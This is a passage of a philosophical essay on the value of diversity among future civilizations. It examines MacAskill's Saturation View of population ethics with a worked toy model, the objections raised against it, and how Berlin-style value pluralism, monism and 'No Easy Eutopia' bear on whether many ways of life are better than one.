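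Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps solve several other problems in population ethics. This supports his particular theory more than it supports valuing variety in general, because the solutions depend on assumptions that someone who values variety could reject.

### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View applies to experiences, although MacAskill says it could apply to whole lives instead. Every experience has a *type*, which covers such things as whether it is joyful or awed, simple or complex, visual or tactile, and what it is about. How good the experience is does not form part of its type. Types make up a landscape in which similar types are close together, like the hues on a color wheel. We can then find the value of a world in three steps:

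1. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own point in the landscape and at nearby points, in proportion to how good it is.
2. A function converts the intensity at each point into *illumination*, or brightness. Brightness rises with intensity, but more and more slowly, and it never reaches a fixed ceiling.
3. We add up the brightness across the whole landscape. We do the same for bad experiences and subtract the result.

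In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) f(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) f(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience around type s, and f is the function that levels off. C(s) is the most value that type s can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region of the landscape.

MacAskill stresses in his replies that, on the Saturation View, a second copy of a blissful experience still adds almost as much value as the first. He contrasts this with the idea that two identical experiences are one experience, so a copy adds nothing. If that were so, changing the color of a background object would restore the copy's full value, and the best future could consist of a huge number of nearly identical lives. The Saturation View avoids this result because near-copies fall in the same small region of the space of possible experiences.

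### A landscape with nine types

Forethought's draft includes a toy version with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold clearly good or clearly bad experiences, and the center holds those that are barely good or barely bad. This version divides the well-being of a clearly good experience equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. The function f(x) = x/(x + 1) converts intensity to brightness, so an intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

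Suppose a world has 36 units of well-being, all of one type, in the middle cell of one side. That cell and its five neighbors each receive 6 units. Each has a brightness of 6/7, or about 0.857, so the world is worth about 5.14.

Now divide the same 36 units equally among the eight outer cells, so that 4.5 units start in each. After they spread, the result is:

| Cells | Intensity in each | Brightness in each | Contribution to value |
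|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 2.625 | 0.724 | 2.90 |
| Four sides | 4.5 | 0.818 | 3.27 |
| Center | 7.5 | 0.882 | 0.88 |
| Total | | | 7.05 |

Concentrating more well-being in one cell can't make up the difference. Ten times as much, 360 units, raises the value of the uniform world only to about 5.90, and no amount will bring it to 6, because that world lights only six cells. The varied world can approach 9. Just 20 units spread evenly over the outer cells are worth about 6.04, which is more than any amount of the single type is worth.

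Repetition starts to matter sooner in the toy version than it would in the full theory. In the full theory, MacAskill expects each experience to light up only a tiny part of the landscape, and near-copies to count almost fully until there are a great many of them.

### Barely good lives and long shots

The philosopher Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Anyone who ranks worlds by total well-being has to accept it. Parfit also showed that two seemingly harmless steps can lead to it. The first step makes every life in an excellent population a little better and adds a vast number of barely good lives, which doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step evens out well-being so that everyone is equal and the average rises slightly, which seems to be an improvement.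 If the added population was large enough, every life is now barely worth living.

MacAskill accepts both steps when the mix of types stays the same. But the second step is then impossible, because in his theory a world of barely good experiences can't be as varied as a world of excellent ones. In the toy version, barely good experiences light only the center cell, so a world of only these is worth less than 1, however large it is. The varied world with 36 units is worth seven times as much.

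Lammens objects to this restriction in a comment on Forethought's post. He argues that barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones, and that assuming otherwise looks like a patch to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. MacAskill replies that the landscape is supposed to capture only variety worth having, and that our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence about which variety that is. This comes close to assuming the answer. He also argues, more persuasively, that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. But this works much better for experiences than for lives, since a life full of ecstasy and agony can be barely worth living overall. MacAskill's version counts experiences, so he accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a population of excellent ones, and he doesn't find that repugnant.

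The ceiling on brightness matters because valuing variety is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A theory that used a logarithm instead would still reward variety, since each repeated experience would add less than the last. But the total would grow without limit, so enough barely good experiences could outweigh any finite population of excellent ones.

The same ceiling limits which gambles are worth taking. Someone who maximizes expected total well-being should give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of a large enough one. But in the toy version no world's value reaches 9, so a guaranteed world worth 7.05 beats any gamble between a better world and an empty one unless the chance of the better world is above about 78 percent.

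### Is a varied world better for anyone?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what anyone gains. A strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. He adds that utilitarians have long doubted that the boundaries between people matter deeply. If all of us are in a sense living one life, the person who gets less in Variety is like a moment in a rich life that could have been slightly more pleasant.

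*The Reified Referent* argues for Thornley's point with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All of these experiences are equally good. Neither person has any reason to prefer one world, so the essay concludes that only an imaginary onlooker could. It considers the reply that nobody feels the sum of everyone's well-being either, and admits that this is puzzling. But it holds that adding only puts together what individuals feel, while discounting a joy because it resembles someone else's brings in something that nobody feels. A reader answered that adding is also a choice of method, since the onlooker could combine the joys in some other way.

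The appeal to a single shared life is the weaker of MacAskill's two replies. Someone who chooses a varied life gets to live all of it, whereas nobody lives all the lives in Variety. Also, if the boundaries between people don't matter, nobody can complain about being sacrificed for others, and many people take that implication as a reason to think the boundaries do matter. His stronger reply will convince only someone who already thinks a world can be better without being better for anyone.

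Vitalik Buterin raised a related worry about inequality. In his example, a billion people have equal, moderately good lives, and there is a small amount of extra wealth to distribute. If there are no tycoons yet, the theory might favor giving all the extra wealth to one person to create a new kind of life. MacAskill concedes that this can happen, but says that making someone happier does not by itself change the type of their experiences. Under the theory, greater inequality never makes a world better if its variety stays the same. He also acknowledges in the Forethought draft that a version of the theory that counts whole lives would favor people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. This is a major reason he prefers to count experiences, though people with unusual experiences would still have an advantage.

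### The problem of cheap suffering

If variety makes good things better, it may also make bad things worse. MacAskill imagines a hell in which every victim suffers a different torture and another in which every victim suffers an exact copy of the worst one. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse, even though its tortures are on average slightly milder. JKM, a commenter on Forethought's post, doesn't share this intuition and just wants less suffering. JKM suspects that we like variety because we have often enjoyed it, and that this biases us when we compare worlds with equal well-being. MacAskill replies that the theory can treat all suffering as a single type, so that varied tortures are no worse than uniform ones.

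That doesn't solve a more serious problem, which arises whenever repeated suffering counts for less, even though each victim's agony is no milder because others have suffered in the same way. Suppose one region of the landscape already contains 99 units of suffering. With the toy function, its brightness is 0.99. Doubling the suffering raises that to about 0.995, so the world loses only about 0.005 in value. A pleasure of 0.01 units in an empty region would more than make up for it. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

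MacAskill could instead let suffering add up without limit. But the value of good experiences would still have a ceiling, so preventing a tiny chance of some vast amount of suffering could outweigh securing a near-certain paradise. He thinks any theory has to accept something like added suffering sometimes counting for almost nothing, accept such extreme gambles, or give up the standard method of multiplying values by probabilities. He would make the first problem rare by setting the ceiling so high that only astronomical numbers of near-copies come close to it.

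### Should the distant past and faraway aliens matter?

On the Saturation View, the value of creating a happy life depends on how many similar experiences exist elsewhere. A standard complaint about theories like this, known as the Egyptology objection, is that we shouldn't need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived to decide whether to have children. Tarsney himself, with Geruso and Spears, uses the objection in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) against a theory that adds up the average well-being of each generation, because the value of adding a life would still depend on lives that seem irrelevant.

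Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's post, adds that we may never find out whether distant aliens have experiences like ours, although the answer could radically change how much our actions matter. The population that our choices can't affect may be large. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) estimates its size cautiously, counting only mammals that have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, treating every nonhuman mammal as a mouse, and giving less weight to animals with fewer cortical neurons and shorter lives. The result is still more than a thousand times the present human population.

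MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety must let some lives affect the value of others, since variety is a relation among them. He also thinks the effect would usually be negligible, because mice and Egyptians matter to our choices only if their experiences fall in the same tiny regions as the ones we might create. Even then, the function could stay almost straight over a wide range. He suggests f(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), which with k = 10 is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even when brightness is halfway to the ceiling. He adds that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something new instead of another replica. Häberli answers that the theory was designed partly to give better verdicts about enormous populations, so its defenders can't dismiss its bad verdicts about them as unusual cases.

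An infinite universe makes the problem worse. If it is varied enough, every possible kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, so the whole landscape is at full intensity and nothing we do makes any difference. MacAskill considers accepting this, but he prefers to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. One more happy life would then improve a saturated world by an infinitely small amount. Helping someone would still be better than not helping, but the theory could not give an ordinary number for how much better it is to end a famine than to cheer up a friend.

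### Who draws the map?

The verdicts of the Saturation View depend heavily on the landscape, and someone has to decide which experiences are similar, how large each region is and how bright it can become. Cosmos Institute objects that a theorist who makes these choices to match their own intuitions will get the results they want. Its essay also borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that we can't know today what people will only discover tomorrow. If future people find forms of life that no one has imagined, a theorist today can't place them in the landscape.

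MacAskill openly treats the landscape as a device for producing a plausible theory, and leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support it. Moral philosophers commonly adjust principles to fit their considered judgments, so this is less damaging than it may seem. But we can't use the theory to decide which differences are worth having. Someone who thinks a hundred sects divided over the date of a festival add nothing of value can place them close together on the landscape, and someone who disagrees can place them farther apart.

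### Diversity as a separate ingredient

Livermore's theory, *heteric welfarism* (from the Greek for "different"), is simpler. It treats diversity of experience as one consideration alongside the amount of well-being and how fairly people share it, whereas the Saturation View builds diversity into how much each good experience counts. Livermore gives no formula for weighing these three against each other, so his theory makes fewer definite predictions and is harder to refute.

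Livermore accepts that valuing diversity can conflict with the Pareto principle. On his theory, an outcome in which someone has a somewhat worse life could be better overall if that life were much more unusual. Valuing diversity can also conflict with equal respect. If doctors could save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group, diversity would favor saving the small group, but Livermore suggests that equal respect may be important enough to override this. He thinks the case for considering diversity is stronger when doctors are allocating a scarce fertility treatment, because that choice affects which people will exist.

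He recommends ignoring diversity when counting suffering, so that pain counts the same whether it is common or rare. His theory can do this without making the worst worlds count for vastly more than the best, because it sets no ceiling on total well-being or suffering. The drawback is that it does not rule out extreme gambles.

It doesn't rule out the Repugnant Conclusion either, though Livermore thinks diversity helps explain why people find that conclusion so repugnant. The philosopher David Heyd described a world "swarming" with people whose lives are barely worth living, and "swarming" makes those people sound alike. Livermore asks us to imagine instead a large population with difficult lives that are as varied and individual as those in a small, flourishing one. He finds it less obvious that preferring the larger world would be repugnant.

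### Varied experiences are not varied values

Both theories count experiences or lives, and the choice between them can change which world is more diverse. In one of Livermore's examples, three people each have three experiences, each of kind X, Y or Z. In the first world, everyone has one of each kind. In the second, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X and then Y twice, and Caleb has X and then Z twice. Each kind occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds are equally diverse if we count experiences, but only the second has any diversity if we count lives. Livermore prefers to count lives, partly because it is hard to isolate a single experience, but he notes that the three names could equally stand for towns.

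A society of contemplatives and a society of warriors might together contain the same experiences as two societies that each include both groups. On MacAskill's preferred version of the Saturation View, the first pair would then be no better than the second.

The theory may not even give much reason to prefer a hundred different civilizations to a hundred copies of one. The copied civilization contains billions of people who differ from one another. In one of MacAskill's illustrations, an experience would need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas before its region was more than half as bright as it could be. A hundred copies of a civilization of ten billion people would contain only a trillion people. Even if each had a billion experiences, repetition would barely reduce the copied future's value.

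Values can still matter indirectly, because they shape experience. Praying to a god one believes in presumably feels different from praying without belief. But two peoples who disagree about whether morality comes from God or from human agreement might have very similar daily experiences. MacAskill suggests in his replies that a future full of varied human lives could still miss most of the possible value if it contained no alien or artificial kinds of experience. On that view, inventing a new sense might do more good than preserving a rival morality.

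A single government that accepted the Saturation View could also produce all of this variety by assigning each region of the galaxy a different kind of life, and nobody would need to disagree with its policy. MacAskill mentions an arrangement in which groups that value variety agree to live differently, but they too would share the value that justifies the plan. Neither theory requires, as Cosmos Institute does, that the variety come from free people.

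These theories support a case for different value systems only if planned variety leaves out experiences worth having. The best candidates are experiences that depend on sincere commitment. A planner could build a monastery and teach people its routines, but a monk who thinks of his vows as a contribution to the galaxy's variety lacks the devotion of one who believes God has called him.

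## If there are many genuine values, do we need many ways of life?

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), the Oxford philosopher whose essays made value pluralism a central topic in political theory, thought that no single society could realize every genuine value. If he was right, a future containing only copies of one civilization would lack some things worth having, however well the copies did by their own standards. But Berlin's pluralism alone is not enough to show that this is a reason to want other civilizations too.

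### Values that conflict

Berlin counted liberty, equality, justice and mercy among the basic human values. He thought these values were objective, so people can't make something valuable just by wanting it, and that conflicts between them were unavoidable. Boutland (2017), in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between joining the French Resistance and staying at home with his ailing mother. Both are worth doing, and whichever he chooses, he fails at the other. Whole societies face similar choices. Berlin remarked that complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs, so a state that protects the weak has to restrict the strong. He concluded that the idea of a perfect society, with every good thing in full, is incoherent, not just hard to achieve.

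Some conflicting values are also *incommensurable*. In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), Berlin and Bernard Williams explain that there is no common scale, such as the utilitarian's happiness, for measuring both values, and no general rule, such as "justice always comes before loyalty", that settles every conflict between them. They deny that this leaves the choice to personal taste. Reasonable people can discuss whether loyalty matters more than justice in a particular case, and may well agree, although the answer could be different in the next case.

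### What Berlin took from Herder

Berlin found an early form of pluralism in two eighteenth-century writers, Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, the philosopher R. G. Collingwood introduced Berlin to both. Herder wrote that every nation has its center of happiness within itself, as every sphere has its center of gravity. Berlin took this to mean that a people's laws, art and manners cohere around its own ideals, so outsiders misjudge them if they apply a foreign standard. Herder complained, for instance, that art historians treated Egyptian sculpture as a failed attempt at Greek sculpture.

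Berlin took a harsher example from Vico, who thought that only a society dominated by ambitious and cruel warriors could have produced the Homeric poems. In his view, later Greeks could not have written the *Iliad* because they were more humane. If Vico was right, humanity gained one good by losing another, and no reform could have kept both.

Berlin thought every culture could have its own center and still be open to criticism from outside. For a relativist, preferring honor to mercy is like preferring champagne to coffee, and there is nothing more to say about it. Berlin thought people could use their imagination to understand ends they don't share, because all these ends belong to a range that any human being might pursue. If people worshipped trees only because trees are made of wood, and could say no more than that, he thought we couldn't recognize what they were doing as the pursuit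 of a value. He also thought the number of human values was finite, and suggested, not very seriously, that it might be 26, 74 or 122.

A pluralist of this kind doesn't have to find something good in every creed. But Berlin's test depends on what human beings can understand, so it offers little help in judging an alien civilization whose aims we couldn't understand.

### "More, to this extent, must mean better"

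Williams drew an argument for variety from these ideas in his introduction to Berlin's *Concepts and Categories* (1978). He left the third premise unstated:

1. There are many genuine values, and they compete with one another.
2. The more a society devotes itself to a single value, the more genuine values it neglects or suppresses.
3. Other things equal, it is bad for a society to neglect or suppress a genuine value.
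4. Therefore, a society that realizes more genuine values is better in that respect.

Williams writes, "More, to this extent, must mean better." The qualification "to this extent" matters because a society could realize many values and still be worse overall because it was poor or violent.

Williams wanted to explain why pluralists have reason to favor liberal societies, and his conclusion compares individual societies. A society with liberty, art and piety is better than one with only piety, but it doesn't follow that the world needs both kinds of society. To reach a conclusion about diversity among civilizations, we have to apply the argument to the world as a whole and add Berlin's claim that no single society can realize every genuine value.

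### Five values, two to a society

Suppose there are five genuine values: liberty, solidarity, honor, contemplation and beauty. Suppose also that any society can fully realize two of them but then has no room for the other three. Three societies can then cover all five if the first has liberty and solidarity, the second honor and beauty, and the third contemplation and liberty.

| Societies | Different values fully realized | Full realizations in total |
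|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 |
| Three copies of the first | 2 | 6 |
| Three different societies | 5 | 6 |
| Ten copies of the first | 2 | 20 |
| Ten societies, one for each possible pair | 5 | 20 |

After the third society, new ones bring new combinations but no new values. If honor joined to beauty is a different good from honor joined to contemplation, there is a reason to want all ten pairs. Otherwise three societies are enough. At two values per society, covering 26 values would take 13 societies, and covering 122 would take 61. These totals assume, arbitrarily, that a society has room for only two values. If each society could realize half of the values, two societies might be enough.

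Three copies of one society and three different societies contain the same number of realizations of values, so anyone who prefers the different societies must care how many different values are realized. Pluralism doesn't imply that preference. A pluralist can refuse to add up realizations of different values because they have no common measure. But replacing the copies with different societies adds honor, beauty and contemplation, and removes liberty from one society and solidarity from two. Without a common measure, a pluralist can't use the theory to show that the gain is greater than the loss. A pluralist may still judge that it is, but that judgment goes beyond the claim that there are many values.

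A society could also pursue all five values at once and realize each to 40 percent. This mixed society neglects none of them, so Williams's argument gives no reason to object to it. In fact, he preferred this kind of society to a single-minded one. We would need separate societies only if fully realizing a value achieves something that many partial realizations can't.

### Why should anyone want more values?

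The philosopher Robert Talisse argues that value pluralism does not imply that we should realize more values. It is a theory about what values are like, including how many there are and whether we can rank them. A violinist can agree that chess and mountaineering are worth doing without having a duty to take them up. Similarly, a society could recognize that honor is a genuine value without having a duty to pursue it.

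In an interview with the Polish legal philosopher Beata Polanowska-Sygulska, the political philosopher John Gray imagined an extreme case, a fanatic who accepts the whole list of intrinsic goods but gives weight to only one or two. Gray asked how a pluralist who refuses to rank values could argue with such a person.

The political theorist George Crowder once criticized the attempt to base liberalism on pluralism but later became its leading defender. In 2015 he defended a version of Williams's argument. He thinks pluralism is already a claim about what is good, because to call liberty and beauty genuine values is to say that human lives go better with them. He had made the same point some years earlier to Polanowska-Sygulska, who had accused him of deriving the value of diversity from the mere fact that people value many things. In *The Value-Pluralism and Liberalism Problem Revisited* (2019),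 she quotes his reply that the argument moves "from value to value" and concedes that it defeats her original criticism. Berlin could less easily have given this reply, because he told Polanowska-Sygulska in a 1997 letter that people seek the values they do because that is how they are made, which is a fact about psychology.

Crowder also relies on incommensurability. If no general ranking places some goods above others, a society that leaves one out needs a reason. In Reset DOC's interview *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*, he says that pluralists won't ignore a significant value or decide against it arbitrarily. This is a fair answer to Gray's fanatic, who has given no reason for caring about only two goods, but it doesn't establish a duty to realize as many goods as possible. A society may have no room for honor, which isn't an arbitrary reason to leave it out, and respecting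 a value may require only that we don't despise or destroy it.

Dimova-Cookson (2021), reviewing Crowder's *The Problem of Value Pluralism*, reports two reasons to want many good options and not just a few excellent ones. The first is that we can't be certain which options are the good ones. The second is that a commitment to many goods protects people from governments that would permit only a few. Both reasons make variety valuable as a means, so they would give no reason to prefer the varied future to someone who was certain which goods were genuine and had no tyranny to fear.

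Crowder defines diversity as a combination of *multiplicity*, the widest possible range of values, and *coherence*, which narrows that range to what suits the purposes of a particular person or community. Coherence would rule out a casino in a monastery, for example. It could also support an argument for many civilizations, since values that would divide one society might each have a place in a different one. But Crowder uses it mainly to explain how a single liberal society should balance its goods.

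Pluralists can also count variety itself as a value. Berlin and Williams accept this in their 1994 reply, as long as variety is one value among others, because giving it overriding importance would be hard to reconcile with pluralism. A pluralist who values variety in this way could prefer the three different societies to the three copies, but would be assuming that variety is good rather than deriving it from the existence of many values.

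### More values or more cultures?

A world can have many cultures but few values. If ten peoples have their own languages, clothes and gods, but all build their lives around honor and solidarity, their world has ten cultures and only two of the five values. Crowder thinks pluralists should put diversity of values first, and want it within each society as well as between them. He cares most about whether individuals can choose among different goods, so he sees little merit in a culture that recognizes only one good.

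On this view, the three different societies don't look much better than the copies. Each citizen can live by two values, as in the copied world, and only someone looking at all three societies would see five. In the mixed society, every citizen has some access to all five.

Dimova-Cookson objects that values exist in practice only as part of some way of life, including traditional and authoritarian ones. She also argues that a value such as justice is itself a compound, built up as people adjust conflicting demands, so values and systems of values are not sharply distinct. If so, a list of five values is too coarse. Contemplation in a Carthusian monastery may be a different good from contemplation in a Zen temple, and the end of either tradition would be a loss not shown by the list. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count values without counting cultures, but it shows only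 that a value needs some culture to sustain it, and many cultures might sustain much the same values.

Crowder and Polanowska-Sygulska debated a legal version of this problem. In 2009, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy for displaying crucifixes in state-school classrooms. The court's Grand Chamber reversed the ruling in 2011, mainly because it thought states should have some discretion in such matters. In *The Crucifix Dispute and Value Pluralism* (2019), Polanowska-Sygulska argued that the first judgment fitted ethical monism and the second was closer in spirit to pluralism.

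In *Value Pluralism: Crucial Complexities* (2019), Crowder replied that she had too simply assumed that pluralism favors cultural diversity over uniform law. He argued that even for a pluralist, a moral question can have one right answer in its context, and that a single law may be more pluralist than many local ones. Suppose each of ten provinces makes its own laws about schools, and in every province a majority devoted to honor and solidarity bans schools that teach anything else. The ten legal systems then allow schools to teach only two values. A single law protecting everyone's right to found a school could make room for all five values in every province. But a single law can also reduce diversity if it imposes the same two values on provinces that would have chosen differently.

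Polanowska-Sygulska answered in *Diversity and Decency* (2020) that she had never held the view Crowder attributed to her. She allowed that one uniform law might produce more diversity of values but said this was not her concern. She argued that Berlin wanted a decent society above all, and that decency sometimes requires limits on diversity of both values and cultures. So neither she nor Crowder would judge how many values people can live by from the number of separate legal systems, and the same caution applies to counting independent civilizations.

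### Gray's case for coexistence

Gray reached a conclusion much friendlier to separate civilizations. He argued that pluralism gives no special support to liberal societies. Rulers who impose a ranking of values on their subjects need only claim that the ranking is part of a worthwhile way of life that could not survive without it. They need not claim that it is the only rational ranking, or even that it is better than those of other countries. A theocrat could therefore admit that liberal societies are good and still refuse to become liberal. Gray recommended a *modus vivendi*, in which different ways of life, liberal and illiberal, find terms for living together in peace.

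Berlin first replied, in conversation with Polanowska-Sygulska, that rulers who reason like this must at least be liberal toward the rest of the world, or they would not be pluralists. By 1997 he had accepted that Gray was right about the logic. He still saw a psychological connection between pluralism and liberalism, because people who understand foreign ways of life are more likely to tolerate them. Polanowska-Sygulska agrees with Berlin, and thinks Gray exaggerated when he went on to call the two rivals. She mentions Joseph Raz, a pluralist and a liberal, and the German jurist Carl Schmitt, a pluralist and an enemy of liberalism.

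If Gray is right, pluralists can't dismiss every illiberal civilization as irrational, but it doesn't follow that the world is better for containing such civilizations. A modus vivendi keeps the peace among societies that already exist. It gives us no reason to found new ones or to regret it if two of them freely merged. Gray's argument also requires the protected way of life to be worthwhile, which is hard to establish where rulers punish anyone who criticizes it.

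Boutland argues more directly for diversity among political communities. He distinguishes personal values, which shape individual lives, from political values, which shape societies, and he thinks pluralism calls for diversity only among societies. But he treats this diversity as an instrumental good, linking it to happiness and to people's personal values, so his argument doesn't show that diversity is good for its own sake.

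### What would require a whole civilization?

An argument from many genuine values to many civilizations needs two further premises. The first is that realizing more values somewhere is better than realizing fewer values more often. This would favor variety, but one large society with room for every value could satisfy it. The case for separate civilizations therefore also depends on a second premise, that some genuine values can be fully realized only if a whole civilization organizes itself around them, and no civilization can do this for all of them.

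Most of the familiar conflicts between values don't show that we need different civilizations. Sartre's young man can't both fight and stay at home, but his neighbor can stay while he goes. Monks and stockbrokers can live in the same city. A conflict within one life shows only that we need different people, and a conflict within one community shows only that we need different communities.

A better candidate is a faith that an entire people shares, so that its courts, holidays and schools all express the same belief. Another is a large economy that works without money or private property. A village of believers in a secular country has something valuable, but not a public life built around its faith. Even a generous federation might be unable to provide this, because its own courts and schools would have to be neutral among its members. If there are several goods of this kind, and it matters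 that each exists somewhere, we have a reason to want several civilizations, but only as many as it takes to realize those goods, which may be far fewer than a hundred.

Unfortunately, these goods are also the hardest on people who don't share them. Vico's heroic age needed cruel men, and a nation united in faith has to deal with citizens who stop believing. Forcing them to conform wouldn't preserve a shared faith, because they would only be pretending to believe. A civilization founded by volunteers could avoid the problem at first, but only until the founders had children, who would be born into its way of life without having chosen it.

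## If one set of values is correct, is moral diversity only error?

Berlin's case for many ways of life depends on there being many genuine values. A value monist believes there is only one, and so thinks that a civilization devoted to anything else is mistaken and wastes much of what it controls. To a monist, variety among such mistakes deserves no praise. Suppose pleasure is the one fundamental value and a hundred civilizations have equal resources. One devotes everything to pleasure. The other ninety-nine pursue honor, piety or national glory, and each produces a fifth as much pleasure along the way. Together, the hundred civilizations produce about 21 percent of the pleasure they could have.

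The argument has three premises:

1. One thing is fundamentally valuable, and it is the same for everyone.
2. Civilizations that put something else first are mistaken, and they realize less of it as a result.
3. A hundred different mistakes are no better than one mistake made a hundred times.

If all three are true, diversity of values adds nothing and usually does a lot of harm. But someone who doesn't know which values are correct may still want it as a hedge.

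The comparison with sums exaggerates the loss. According to a hedonist, a civilization devoted to family life has the wrong theory of value, but it may still produce a lot of pleasure. If each of the ninety-nine produced 95 percent as much as the hedonist civilization, the hundred together would produce only about 5 percent less pleasure than if all were hedonist.

### Two kinds of unity

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that widespread moral disagreement shows that the processes behind most moral beliefs are unreliable. If moral truths are objective, people who disagree about a fundamental moral question can't all be right, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. One of his examples comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and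 the poem presents this as part of a happy ending.

Sinhababu would keep only the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. He thinks that when we attend to pleasure, we find that it is good, just as we find that a sound has volume, and that introspection is generally reliable about what experiences are like. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he adds that moral truth is the same for all possible beings, and that any culture that denied pleasure's goodness would be wrong.

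An ascetic could agree with Sinhababu about how pleasure feels and still deny that feeling good makes it good. Sinhababu's claim that only pleasure is good is harder to defend, because it depends on there being no other reliable source of moral belief, and he allows that someone might discover one. He recommends doubting other values rather than rejecting them outright. So even if his argument works, it doesn't prove that honor is worthless, though it gives us no reason to admire a civilization devoted to it.

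The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a different kind of unity in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He was not a strict monist, because he did not reduce every value to one. Hurka (2011) explains in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs* that Dworkin thought values such as liberty, equality and democracy cannot conflict when properly understood, because the best interpretation of each is the one that fits best with the others.

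In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2011), Dworkin compared defining liberty and equality to solving simultaneous equations. If liberty means being free to do what you want with what is morally yours, we need a theory of justice to know what liberty is. A fair tax then doesn't reduce anyone's liberty, since the money was not rightfully theirs. If Dworkin was right, we don't need one civilization to pursue liberty and another to pursue equality, and a society that gave up either for the other would have misunderstood both.

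Dworkin left much more room for variety in how individuals live. He thought governments must let people decide for themselves what counts as a good life, and that facing this question themselves is part of living well. He also expected responsible people to often arrive at different value systems, each fully coherent, though he didn't conclude that all would be right.

Hurka mentions a common objection, that coherence helps to justify a set of beliefs only if some of them are credible on their own. A caste society might have a coherent account of duty, honor and justice. If a hundred civilizations each had a coherent value system, we would need something besides coherence to tell which, if any, was right.

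### How narrow is the target?

There are reasons besides monism to think that most civilizations would waste their resources. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half of that value. They argue that without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of the futures humanity might reach would be mostly great. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, and able to choose among many cultures, and argue that even this future might fall far short.

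A single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. People could be mistaken about what well-being is, or about what they owe to digital minds, and live contentedly with the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, rather than their sum. If so, a civilization that scores 80 percent on each of five factors achieves only 33 percent of the possible value, and one that scores perfectly on four but 10 percent on the fifth achieves only 10 percent.

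A second reason applies to theories on which value grows in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a society that used every galaxy might fall short, because the best uses of resources may be far better than the rest. As evidence, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's memories of their best moments are weak evidence of how efficiently a future civilization could turn matter into value.

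Putting a ceiling on value makes scale less important, but it often makes the target narrow in another way. If we count good and bad things separately, each with its own ceiling, a civilization spread over all the stars within reach could miss the target by putting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill find one sort of theory that is easier to satisfy, though they consider it implausible. It subtracts the bad from the good first, then sets a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes.

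If they are right, we should hope for a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction over many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. They add that it might still be wrong to choose such a gamble on other people's behalf. But a civilization that falls short of a near-best future is not worthless. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best one can make it sound barren, when our own world with all the pain removed might be an equally tiny fraction. The argument also assumes that we can rank any two futures, which people who believe in incommensurable values may deny.

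### Does one value require one way of life?

A narrow target can contain a lot of variety, because "narrow" refers to the share of possible futures that hit it, not their number. Suppose there are a trillion possible kinds of civilization, and only one in a million comes within 10 percent of the best. The target then includes a million kinds, and a future that contained a hundred of them would lose at most 10 percent of the achievable value. If a future's value is the product of several factors and diversity is one of them, a uniform future might miss the target. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal.

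Monism also allows for variety among the things that have value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes values from their *bearers*, the things that possess them, and nearly everyone accepts that there are many bearers. A hedonist can think that chess and swimming are equally good if people get equal pleasure from them. But someone who wants as much pleasure as possible would still build the civilization that produces it most efficiently every time, even if its advantage were tiny. Building a variety of civilizations would then sacrifice little pleasure, but that doesn't make the variety good.

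The best life may also depend on the kind of creature living it. A life that suits a sociable ape would make an octopus miserable, so a monist who cares about both should want them to live differently. However, this is only a reason to provide for beings who already exist. A monist who could decide which beings to create might create only the kind that turns resources into value most efficiently.

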